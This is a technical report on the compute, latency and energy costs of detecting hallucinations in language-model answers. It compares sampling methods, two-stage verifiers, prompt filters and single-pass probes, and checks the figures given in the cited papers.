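The expected entropy is 5/12, or about 0.42 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The highest possible value for two meanings is 0.69 nats. The table compares the two estimates for several sets of samples.

| Samples | Entropy by counting | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical | 0 | 0.42 |
| 10 identical | 0 | 0.25 |
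| 2 of one meaning, 1 of the other | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Ciosek and colleagues used an α of 0.5 in their main experiments, which would give 0.29 for three identical samples. They also tried 0.1 and 1 on one dataset and found that the choice made little difference.

### What the sequence probabilities add

This formula alone wouldn't improve AUROC much at a fixed number of samples. Two samples, for example, either match or differ. Both methods rate a mismatch as riskier, so they rank the answers identically.

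The improvement comes from also using the probability that the model assigned to each sampled answer as a whole. If the model gives the exact string "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.9, since other wordings can only add to it. The detector therefore discards every set of probabilities that breaks this lower bound. When several strings share a meaning, their probabilities add up to a higher bound.

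In the example with three identical samples, a bound of 0.9 would lower the expected entropy from 0.42 to 0.18. The standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, would fall from 0.20 to 0.09. Without the bound, seven more identical samples would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.16.

The standard version of semantic entropy also uses sequence probabilities, but it rescales them so that the probabilities of the sampled meanings add up to 1. If every sample has the same meaning, that meaning gets a probability of 1 and the entropy is 0, whether the model gave the string a probability of 0.9 or 0.09. The lower bounds differ between these two cases.

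Token probabilities should help much less with long answers. If a model gives each token of a 70-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0006, and a lower bound that small rules out almost nothing.

The result also depends strongly on how many meanings are possible, which has to be estimated. With α at 1, three identical samples give an expected entropy of 0 if one meaning is possible, 0.42 if two are and 0.73 if three are. Ciosek and colleagues counted how many meanings the model produced for each prompt in a separate set, and weighted each number by how often it occurred. The final estimate averages over the possible numbers of meanings, leaving out any smaller than the number already found in the samples.

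### When to stop sampling

The same calculation gives a variance for the entropy, so the detector can draw more samples for difficult prompts and fewer for easy ones. It stops sampling once the variance falls to a chosen level. The paper states this condition backwards, with sampling continuing until the variance is *at least* the chosen level. But it also says that a higher level means accepting a rougher estimate from fewer samples, which is true only if sampling stops when the variance falls below that level.

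Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B, using questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). For each combination of model and dataset, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They used 200 prompts to fit the weights for the number of meanings and the other 800 for testing. Generating the answers took more than a week on one GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor.

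The table shows AUROC for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, with the same number of samples for every prompt.

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.500 | 0.670 | 0.734 | 0.761 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.688 | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.778 |

Five samples with the Bayesian estimate did as well as eight with counting. Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the lead was 0.071 with two samples and 0.016 with five. The method is therefore most useful when very few samples can be taken.

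The 59% figure comes from an earlier version of the paper by Ciosek and colleagues, and the published version gives 53%. At either figure, the cost ratio of a ten-sample detector falls from 10 to between 5 and 6. For a million short answers a day on Sonnet 5.5, the samples would cost about $4,000 to $4,500 instead of $7,600.

The method needs sequence probabilities, which some providers don't supply. It also needs the extra prompts for fitting, though nobody has to label their answers as right or wrong. Fitting on all 100 answers to each of 200 prompts would take 20,000 generations. If the detector uses about four fewer samples per answer, it would save that many generations after roughly 5,000 answers.

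With Mistral, the Bayesian estimate needed at least three samples to outperform simpler detectors. One of these, which uses only the probability of a single low-temperature answer, scored 0.672 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.697 for the Bayesian estimate with ten samples.

A later method, described in *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), needs no separate fitting data. It estimates the number of meanings separately for each prompt, from a few initial samples. It measures each word's importance by how much the meaning changes when the word is removed, then looks at how probable the important words were. If only one word matters and it had a probability of 0.5, the estimate is about two meanings.

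Sun and colleagues' detector also searches deliberately for other meanings. It replaces an important word with a likely alternative, such as "Lyon" for "Paris", and has the model finish the answer. The detector weights each of these answers by the probability of its replacement word, because they would otherwise be overrepresented. When the number of samples was small, it needed about half as many as existing methods for comparable detection. This approach requires even more access to the model, because it uses the alternatives to each word and restarts the model in the middle of an answer.

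### Choosing a mix of checks for a fixed budget

Another way to use fewer samples is to combine a few of them with a different kind of check. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sets a maximum number of LLM calls per answer, then searches for the best combination of detectors within that limit. The candidates included SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model, perplexity and P(True), which uses one short call to ask whether the answer is correct and reads off the probability of "True". About ten candidates give only around 1,000 combinations, and trying them all took 1.8 seconds.

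On TriviaQA, the best combination with five calls scored an F1 of 0.8619, compared with 0.8614 for SelfCheckGPT with ten samples. Both correctly judged 80.1% of the answers. In a separate comparison, P(True) and SelfCheckGPT together did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine.

The F1 scores make the detector look better than it is, because they measure how well it identifies *correct* answers, and about 69% of the answers were correct. A detector that approved every answer would have scored 0.8157. Accuracy is a better guide, and it rose from 74.9% with one call to 80.1% with five, compared with 68.9% for approving every answer.

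Extra calls stopped helping earlier on the other datasets. On summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark of labelled hallucinations, the best combination took only two calls. But Valentin and colleagues left out the sampling detectors on these datasets, so the results show only how quickly asking the model different direct questions stops adding new information.

Unlike the Bayesian estimate, this approach needs answers labelled as right or wrong. Valentin and colleagues used 80% of their data to calibrate the scores, or about 14,000 questions for TriviaQA.

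### Checking only the doubtful answers

Valentin and colleagues give every answer the same set of checks. A two-stage detector applies a cheap check to every answer and an expensive one only where the first result is unclear. Its average cost per answer is:

average cost = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ is the number of tokens the first check uses, *c*₂ is the number the second uses, and *q* is the share of answers that go on to the second. If 20% of answers go to a second check that uses 16 times as many tokens as the base response, that check adds an average of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 times the base response's tokens per answer. Running it on every answer would add 16 times the base response's tokens.

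The table shows how the average depends on the first stage, with a second stage that costs 16 times the base response.

| First stage | 10% sent on | 20% sent on | 50% sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tokens | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8 |
| One sample | 2.6 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Ten samples | 11.6 | 13.2 | 18 |

A first stage of ten samples saves little, and if half the answers go on to the second stage, the two stages together use more queries than running the second check on every answer. The first stage therefore has to use very few queries. One candidate is the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, which takes no extra queries.

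In the formula, *c*₂ is the average cost of checking the answers that go on to the second stage. It may be higher than the average for all answers, because long answers have more places to go wrong and cost more to check. If the second-stage answers cost twice as much to check as the rest, multiplying *q* by the average for all answers will underestimate the total cost.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the formula to any number of stages by multiplying each stage's cost by the share of answers that reach it. Its first stage reads token probabilities and settles 57.4% of queries, leaving 42.6% for later stages. The paper reports a total cost of about 0.716 times that of running every detector on every query. But it also describes the first stage as free, and the formula would then give a ratio of at most 0.426.

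### A second model for the uncertain cases

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested a two-stage detector that uses a second model. They first estimated the limit on how well a detector could do by comparing one model's samples with each other. To do this, they trained a small neural network to predict errors from the full table of entailment scores between samples. The best existing detectors already came close to this limit. Adding answers from another model raised the limit, even in some cases where the other model was weaker.

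Their detector works as follows:

1. The original model answers the question ten more times at temperature 1.
2. An entailment model compares every pair of samples, and the detector subtracts the average entailment score from 1 to get an inconsistency score.
3. If the score is below a lower threshold, the detector accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the detector flags it.
4. If the score falls between the two, a second model, the verifier, answers the question ten times. The detector then measures how far the two models' answers disagree and uses that to decide.

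With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the detector would accept an answer that scored 0.1, call the verifier for one that scored 0.4 and flag one that scored 0.8. A wider interval between the thresholds means more calls to the verifier.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, using 400 questions to set the thresholds and 400 to test them. The next table shows how many questions had to be sent to the verifier, Llama-3-70B, to keep a given share of the largest improvement in AUROC.

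| Dataset | Largest gain in AUROC | For 70% of the gain | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65% | 72% |

Keeping 95% of the gain took 13.5% to 28% fewer verifier calls than checking every question. This is a modest reduction, and the paper's phrase "very low computational cost" seems overstated. Choosing the uncertain questions does help, since sending a random 70% of the questions to the verifier would probably keep only about 70% of the gain, but the detector still needed the verifier for 40% to 50% of them.

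The total saving is smaller still, because every question needs ten samples in the first stage. If the verifier's samples are equally long, the full method uses 20 times as many tokens as the base response. Settling for 95% of the gain lowers this to between 17.2 and 18.7 times, a saving of 7% to 14%.

Skipping verifier calls saves more computation when the verifier is much bigger than the original model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter verifier, the second stage takes about ten times as much computation as the first, so skipping 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls saves 12% to 25% of the total.

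Calling the verifier less often sometimes also improved detection. When Llama-2-13B checked the answers of the stronger Llama-3-70B, AUROC rose and then fell as more questions went to the verifier. A weak verifier can help settle uncertain cases, but it can also override the stronger model when that model is right.

A cheaper first stage can reduce the number of expensive checks much further. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes one that runs on an ordinary processor and compares the words in an answer with a table of how common words are. The paper reports that it is about 100,000 times as fast as conventional detection, but its AUROC is 0.15 lower. On FRANK, a set of machine-written summaries with labelled errors, sending 10% of the inputs to an expensive detector preserved most of that detector's accuracy. The first stage is weak at spotting reasoning errors, because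 a faulty argument can consist entirely of common words.

### Skipping prompts that need no check

A first stage can also look at the prompt instead of the answer. In December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, announced a detector called HaluGate that first classifies whether a prompt needs fact-checking (such as "When was Einstein born?") or not (such as "Write a poem about autumn"). The classifier takes about 12 milliseconds and was 96.4% accurate on its validation data.

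If the prompt needs a check, HaluGate looks for source material that the model received, such as a retrieved document or database search result. In vLLM's example, a tool's output gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model writes 1950 and 500 metres. A small model marks the words that the source doesn't support, here "1950" and "500 meters". An entailment model then classifies each marked phrase as either contradicting the source or going beyond it.

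HaluGate typically takes 76 milliseconds in total, and 162 in slow cases, and uses no LLM tokens. The time grows with the length of the source, from about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens to 365 for 16,000. If there is no source material, HaluGate can only label the answer as unverified, so it can't replace a sampling detector for questions that a model answers from memory.

A fast detector is also not necessarily accurate. The model that marks unsupported words reached an F1 of only 0.59 on its own, and vLLM gives no figure for that model combined with the entailment model.

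If about 35% of prompts need no check, filtering them out can save at most about 35% of the detection time, assuming all checks take equally long. vLLM's claim that this filtering makes detection 72.2% more efficient therefore doesn't follow. With a 4,000-token source and 12 milliseconds for the filter, the average time would fall from 125 milliseconds to 12 + 0.65 × 125 = 93 milliseconds, a saving of about 25%.

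The same kind of filter could save far more if it ran before a sampling detector, because each skipped prompt would save ten generations instead of a tenth of a second. If 35% of prompts needed no check, the ten samples would use an average of 6.5 times as many tokens as the base response, down from 10 times.

Filtering out prompts that need no fact check could also prevent false alarms. Valentin and colleagues give the example of asking for a lunch recipe. One sample may describe a tomato soup and another a quinoa salad, so they disagree even though neither contains an error. But HaluGate's filter treats help with code as needing no fact check, even though Nguyen Tung and colleagues found plenty of mistaken explanations of code to test their detectors on.

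### Slow answers

Methods that use fewer queries on average can make some users wait longer. A detector that decides after each sample whether to draw another can't draw its samples in parallel. At the 1.7 seconds per sample assumed earlier, six samples would take about 10 seconds.

Sampling in batches avoids most of this delay. The detector could draw three samples alongside the base response, then seven more only if the variance is still too high. If 40% of answers needed the second batch, the average would be 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 samples, a saving close to the one Ciosek and colleagues report. Those 40% would take an extra 1.7 seconds, and the rest would have almost no delay.

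A two-stage detector has the same problem whenever its first stage depends on the answer. Suppose the second stage is the rewording detector from the earlier timing example, which takes 7.6 seconds. If 20% of answers need it, the average delay is 1.5 seconds, but one user in five waits 7.6 seconds. A chatbot that must finish checking within two seconds of writing its answer would miss that deadline on the answers that most need checking. Starting the second stage early for every answer would remove the delay but lose the reduction in queries. A filter that uses only the prompt avoids this trade-off because it can run before the model has written anything.

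The share of doubtful answers can also change after launch. If users start asking about an unfamiliar subject and *q* rises from 20% to 60%, the second stage's average token use in the earlier example rises from 3.2 to 9.6 times that of the base response.

### Errors that never reach the second stage

A two-stage detector can't catch an error that its first stage accepts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the model repeats 60 of those errors in every sample. A first stage based on agreement would accept all 60, so the detector's recall would be at most 70%, even with a perfect second stage.

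Using a second model only when the first is inconsistent has a weakness. Results from Tan and colleagues suggest that a different model is most useful against repeated errors, but these errors have the lowest inconsistency scores, so they are the least likely to be sent to the second model. This may be why Xue and colleagues had to send such a large share of questions to the verifier to keep most of the gain.

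The model's training can make the problem worse. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give answers with nearly the same meaning even when the models are uncertain.

Adaptive sampling also misses errors that the model repeats across samples, but taking the skipped samples would not have caught them. A two-stage detector loses more when it skips its second check, because that check might have caught the error.

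A partial remedy is to also send a random sample of the accepted answers to the second stage. If the first stage accepts 80% of answers and the detector rechecks 5% of those, rechecking adds, on average, 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 times the tokens in the base response. This would catch only about one in 20 of the accepted errors that the second stage can recognise, but the operator could estimate from the sample how many such errors are getting through and adjust the thresholds.

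## Can a single answer reveal what repeated sampling reveals?

For short factual answers, the token probabilities of a single answer can identify hallucinations about as well as ten further samples. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) reached a mean AUROC of 0.820 using one token of the base response, compared with 0.793 for agreement among ten samples. Single-pass detectors like this one add no LLM tokens because they use only what the model computed while producing the base response. But they need token probabilities or internal activations, and most of the evidence for them comes from answers a few words long.

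### First-token confidence

If a model has to name the capital of Australia in as few words as possible, its first token usually commits it to a city. Drawing ten samples is an indirect way to find out how firm that commitment was, because the model has already computed a probability for every token it could have started with. Gabriel and Wang's detector reads those probabilities directly:

1. The model answers once, taking the most likely token at every step.
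2. The detector skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token that carries content.
3. It takes the 100 most likely candidates for that position and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
4. It computes their entropy *H*, divides by the highest possible value, ln 100, and subtracts the result from 1.

first-token confidence = 1 − *H* / ln 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 candidates are equally likely. In this invented example, each city's name begins with a different token.

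| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the model's wrong answer, "Sydney", gets the highest score of the three. First-token confidence therefore misses confident errors, just as sampling does.

Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence on 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7, grouped them by meaning with an entailment model, and measured the share that meant the same as the base response. The sampling method takes 11 generations per question plus the grouping, while first-token confidence takes one.

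| Questions | Model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | No |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | Yes |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | Yes |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | No |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | No |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | Yes |

First-token confidence scored higher in all six comparisons, but the difference was significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang didn't tune the sampling settings. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes samples vary less than the model's own probabilities would, and this may have lowered semantic agreement's scores. It is safer to treat the two methods as tied, but first-token confidence is still attractive because it uses fewer tokens.

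The two signals overlap heavily. Combining them raised AUROC over first-token confidence alone by an average of 0.021 and at most 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA, and that gain requires generating all ten samples. A simpler comparison helps explain the overlap. When Gabriel and Wang checked only whether the samples began with the same word as the base response, mean AUROC was 0.752, significantly worse than first-token confidence in all six comparisons, because ten first words give only a rough estimate of probabilities that the detector can read exactly.

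None of this applies to long answers. The prompt asked for as few words as possible, and the answers could not exceed 32 tokens. A model that writes full sentences might begin with "The" whether or not it knows the capital, and the detector doesn't skip "The". Even in a short answer, uncertainty can take a token or two to appear, since a model that gives similar probabilities to John Adams and John Tyler may give "John" a high probability. In a biography, the first token has almost no bearing on a date in the fourth sentence.

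### Learning from every token

A detector can use the probabilities at every position instead of relying on one. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) start by computing the entropy over the 15 most likely candidates at each token and averaging it over the whole answer. This average needs no training.

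Their learned version gives each rank its own weight, so the most likely candidate's contribution to the entropy can count differently from the tenth's. It uses each rank's maximum contribution across the answer as well as its average, because an average can hide a single doubtful date in an otherwise confident sentence. With 15 candidates, there are 15 weights for the averages, 15 for the maximums and a constant, or 31 in total. Logistic regression fits them to answers labelled right or wrong.

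The table shows AUROC averaged over four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The learned weights come from TriviaQA in all three rows.

| Test | SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | Average entropy | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| WebQuestions | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Financial report, missing page | 0.694 | 0.820 | 0.869 |

The learned score beat SelfCheckGPT with every model on every test. However, Moslonka and colleagues used a variant of SelfCheckGPT that compares texts by word similarity, not the LLM variant that was most accurate in the original experiments. In the financial test, the model answered 50 questions about one 81-page company report, with and without the relevant page. The detector had to identify the answers written without the page, which is different from identifying wrong answers. That would be useful for a chatbot that looks up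 documents, because a high score could trigger another search.

The score fell from 0.843 on TriviaQA to 0.693 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. This could mean that the method does worse on new material, but SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, fell by almost as much, so the WebQuestions answers may just be harder to judge.

Averaging over all tokens also includes uncertainty about wording in the score. Moslonka and colleagues found that this caused false alarms, especially near the start of an answer. First-token confidence is measured only at the start, so it probably depends on the terse prompt to keep uncertainty about wording out of the score.

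### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

With access to a model's internal activations, a detector can try to predict the result of sampling without drawing any samples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For each training question, they had the model answer once and stored the activations from one layer at one token. They then drew ten samples at temperature 1, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained the probe, using logistic regression, to predict that label from the stored activations.

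Training requires sampling, but nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. A training set of 700 questions takes 7,000 samples, as many as a ten-sample detector uses to check 700 answers. After training, each check needs only a small calculation.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of semantic entropy also fell, although it had been trained on questions without passages. This suggests that the probe had learned something about the model's uncertainty, not just which questions tend to be hard.

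Predicting semantic entropy is different from detecting errors. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes beat similar probes trained on right and wrong answers by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and answer length, but they did worse than repeated sampling.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained and tested probes on the same type of question. BioASQ has biomedical questions, and MedicalQA has medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options. The row for both probes together averages their results for the individual models.

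| Detector | Extra samples | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0 | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Both probes together | 0 | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Average token probability | 0 | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |

The semantic entropy probe trailed sampling by 0.04 to 0.09. Part of that gap may be because Phillips and colleagues used activations from just before the answer began. Kossen and colleagues had found that activations from the end of the answer predict semantic entropy slightly better. Adding the correctness probe closed the gap on TriviaQA but not on the medical questions.

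A correctness probe can also pick up errors that sampling misses. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of 0, so sampling couldn't separate them. The probe gave these answers a range of scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier. Its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. A single pass can therefore reveal more than repeated sampling, if there are enough labelled answers to train the probe. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences for individual models could be due to chance.

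Probes don't always beat simpler measures. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared correctness probes with the average probability of the answer's tokens on 500 TriviaQA questions. Token probability did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Phillips and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset.

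Different labeling methods may explain some of this disagreement. Roy and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference, while Phillips and colleagues used an LLM judge. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that, for one model, perplexity (a close relative of average token probability) looked much better when word matching determined the labels than when an LLM judge did.

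Unlike output probabilities, probes can work before the model writes anything, so a chatbot could look up a source or decline the question without first generating an answer. However, the signal is weak at that point. For Qwen2.5-7B, Roy and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.630 before the first token.

### One pass is not always free

Extracting information from activations can take a lot of computation. The detector in *HalluSAE* needs only one pass but uses 2.3 times as much computation as plain generation, compared with 5 times for SelfCheckGPT with five samples. Another table in the paper lists 6.5 times for the same five-sample setup, possibly because that figure includes the model that compares the samples.

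HalluSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Individual features are easier to interpret than raw activations. One feature, for example, was active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993. The detector converts activations from 13 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, producing 131,072 features per layer, and a classifier uses 100 of them.

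The extra work seems to improve performance on unfamiliar questions. The next table compares HalluSAE with SAPLMA, a plain probe on one layer, after both were trained on 1,260 labelled answers from HaluEval.

| Detector | Relative cost | HaluEval | TriviaQA, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 1.3 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HalluSAE | 2.3 | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10.8 | 0.628 | 0.719 |

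HalluSAE could probably need much less computation. Its formula calculates each feature separately, so once the developers have chosen 100 features, a deployed detector shouldn't need to compute the rest. The computation listed for the final classifier, half that of running a 9-billion-parameter model, also looks far too high for a calculation on 100 numbers. The detection results come from a single model, and using the method on another would require a sparse autoencoder trained for that model.

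### Access, labels and new subjects

Each method replaces the cost of sampling with some other requirement.

| Detector | Access to the model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | Token probabilities at one position | None |
| Average entropy | Token probabilities at every position | None |
| Learned entropy score | Token probabilities at every position | Answers labelled right or wrong |
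| Semantic entropy probe | Internal activations | Questions with ten samples each |
| Correctness probe | Internal activations | Answers labelled right or wrong |
| HalluSAE | Internal activations and a sparse autoencoder | Answers labelled right or wrong |
| Sampling with discrete semantic entropy | Text only | None |

Internal activations are generally available only to people who run the model themselves. Some companies' interfaces return token probabilities, but only for a few candidate tokens. OpenAI's limit was 20 when Moslonka and colleagues wrote their paper, which was enough for their method because its performance levelled off at about 8 to 10. Gabriel and Wang used 100 candidates and didn't test smaller numbers. Twenty may be enough for their method too, since the candidates outside the top ten typically held less than 0.01% of the probability in one model that Moslonka and colleagues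 examined. But an uncertain first token would spread its probability more widely.

Even methods that need no training need some labelled answers to set a sensible alarm threshold. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reduces the labelling needed by using only answers known to be free of hallucinations. Its method records the distribution of token entropies in those answers, then tests whether a new answer's entropies fit that distribution.

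Trained detectors can also fail on new material. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained correctness probes on medical exam questions, then tested them on questions that differed in one way at a time. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.775 on questions like those in training. It fell by about 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties and by about 0.10 when an LLM rewrote the questions as clinical notes, patients' questions or casual messages. On two other collections of medical exam questions, it fell by 0.12 and 0.21. The larger drop left the probes at 0.52 to 0.60, close to guessing.

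The change of question format didn't explain that drop, since rewriting 100 of the new questions in the style of the training set left AUROC at 0.56. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how each exam's writers made up the wrong answers. Thresholds also varied with writing style. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, so an operator who set it on textbook questions could flag far too many or too few answers to patients' questions.

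### When only sampling will do

If an interface returns only text, sampling is the only way to measure how much the model's possible answers vary. Pesaranghader and Li note that even token-level entropy then has to be estimated from several generations. A customer could instead ask the model to state its confidence, which takes one short call. In Gabriel and Wang's test, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement.

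Reasoning models are a harder case, even when their probabilities are available. A model may settle on "Sydney" during its hidden reasoning, which makes the first token of its final answer nearly certain. The uncertainty would then show up only in the reasoning, or in a second run that reaches "Canberra". Gabriel and Wang didn't test reasoning models, and Moslonka and colleagues also left out long reasoning.

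Detecting hallucinations in long answers doesn't always require sampling. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) presents probes that flag invented entities in long texts. According to Mishra and colleagues, probes trained on long texts also worked on short questions, but probes trained on short answers didn't work on long texts. An operator who lacks the model's weights or labelled long answers for training would still have to question the model about each claim.

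## Where can multi-query detectors be run, and where do they cost too much?

Multi-query detectors are practical when the checks can wait, when only a small share of answers needs checking, or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. They take too much compute to check every answer on a phone or a busy server. If a server spends half its capacity on answering, and a check takes 15 times as much compute as an answer, the other half can check only about 7% of the answers.

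### Battery, heat and memory on a phone

*How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy that five small models use on Pixel phones. The table starts from its results for short yes/no questions on a Pixel 8 Pro, with prompts of 51 to 65 tokens and answers of 116 to 119 tokens. The last two columns scale those results to ten samples. The first of these assumes the phone reads the prompt again for every sample, and the second assumes it reuses that work from the base response.

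| Model | One answer | Ten samples, prompt read again | Ten samples, prompt reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 99 joules, 18 seconds | 988 joules, 178 seconds | 729 joules, 116 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 193 joules, 48 seconds | 1,935 joules, 476 seconds | 445 joules, 71 seconds |

A 5,000 mAh phone battery holds roughly 70,000 joules, so checking one answer would use between 0.6% and 2.8% of a charge. The check would also take one to eight minutes, which is a bigger problem than the battery use.

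Verification calls can be even worse on a phone because they are mostly input. Input is cheap at cloud prices, but on Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen models, reading a token took three to six times as much energy as writing one. Llama used 373 joules to read a 179-token prompt, nearly twice the energy of a complete short answer. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to software that doesn't process prompt tokens in parallel. But some phones with a dedicated AI chip read prompts 15 to 25 times as fast as they write, according to *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

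Heat also limits repeated queries on a phone. Zou and colleagues say that the back of a phone should stay below 42°C for comfort, and that back-to-back requests can keep raising its temperature. They also cite an earlier study in which a phone running at full speed handled about 500 prompts before it shut down. With ten extra samples per answer, the phone could check about 45 answers per charge. Their own software slows the chip to a speed that still suits a reader, but this cuts the phone's total energy use by at most 11%, and the user would wait longer for a check.

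An app may not have permission to make the extra calls. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, Android gives each app a quota for Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, and rejects requests that come too quickly. A second quota can limit battery use over a longer period, such as a day. Apps can use the model only while they are open on the screen, so they can't check the day's answers overnight while the phone charges.

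Memory is less of an obstacle. Storing Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks it from 6.4 gigabytes to about 1.6. An entailment model with 400 million weights at 16 bits adds 0.8 gigabytes, half the size of the compressed Llama model. The detector in *HALT*, which reads token probabilities, has only 5 million parameters and would need about 0.01 gigabytes.

### Do five samples help on small models?

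Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested detectors on two models of this size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both at 4-bit precision. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions from memory, and the sampling detectors drew five samples per question. The table shows AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | Extra samples | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0 | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
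| Word overlap | 5 | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 5 | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Token margin uses the token probabilities of the base response, adjusted for length. Word overlap measures how much of the base response's wording also appears in the samples.

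The ranking of the four detectors nearly reversed between Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of −0.80 (−1 would be a complete reversal). Semantic entropy rose from last on Llama to first on Qwen, while word overlap fell from first to third. But four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways, and four of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so a reversal this strong would occur by chance one time in six.

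The scores are also very uncertain because Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5. Each of Qwen's five right answers determines a fifth of its score. If one of them moved past 35 of the 195 wrong answers in the ranking, AUROC would change by 0.036, the whole gap between Qwen's best and worst detectors. The audit is a good reason to test a detector on the model you plan to use, but it isn't a sound basis for choosing one.

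The labels may be part of the problem. Llama-2-7B, an older model, answered 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage in the experiment by Kossen and colleagues, so 6% and 2.5% look suspiciously low. Mittal and Mittal labelled answers by matching their text to the reference, which may have rejected some correct ones. On their second dataset, TruthfulQA, a different automatic method was too lenient, marking about 60% of answers as correct when published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. Every detector scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on that dataset.

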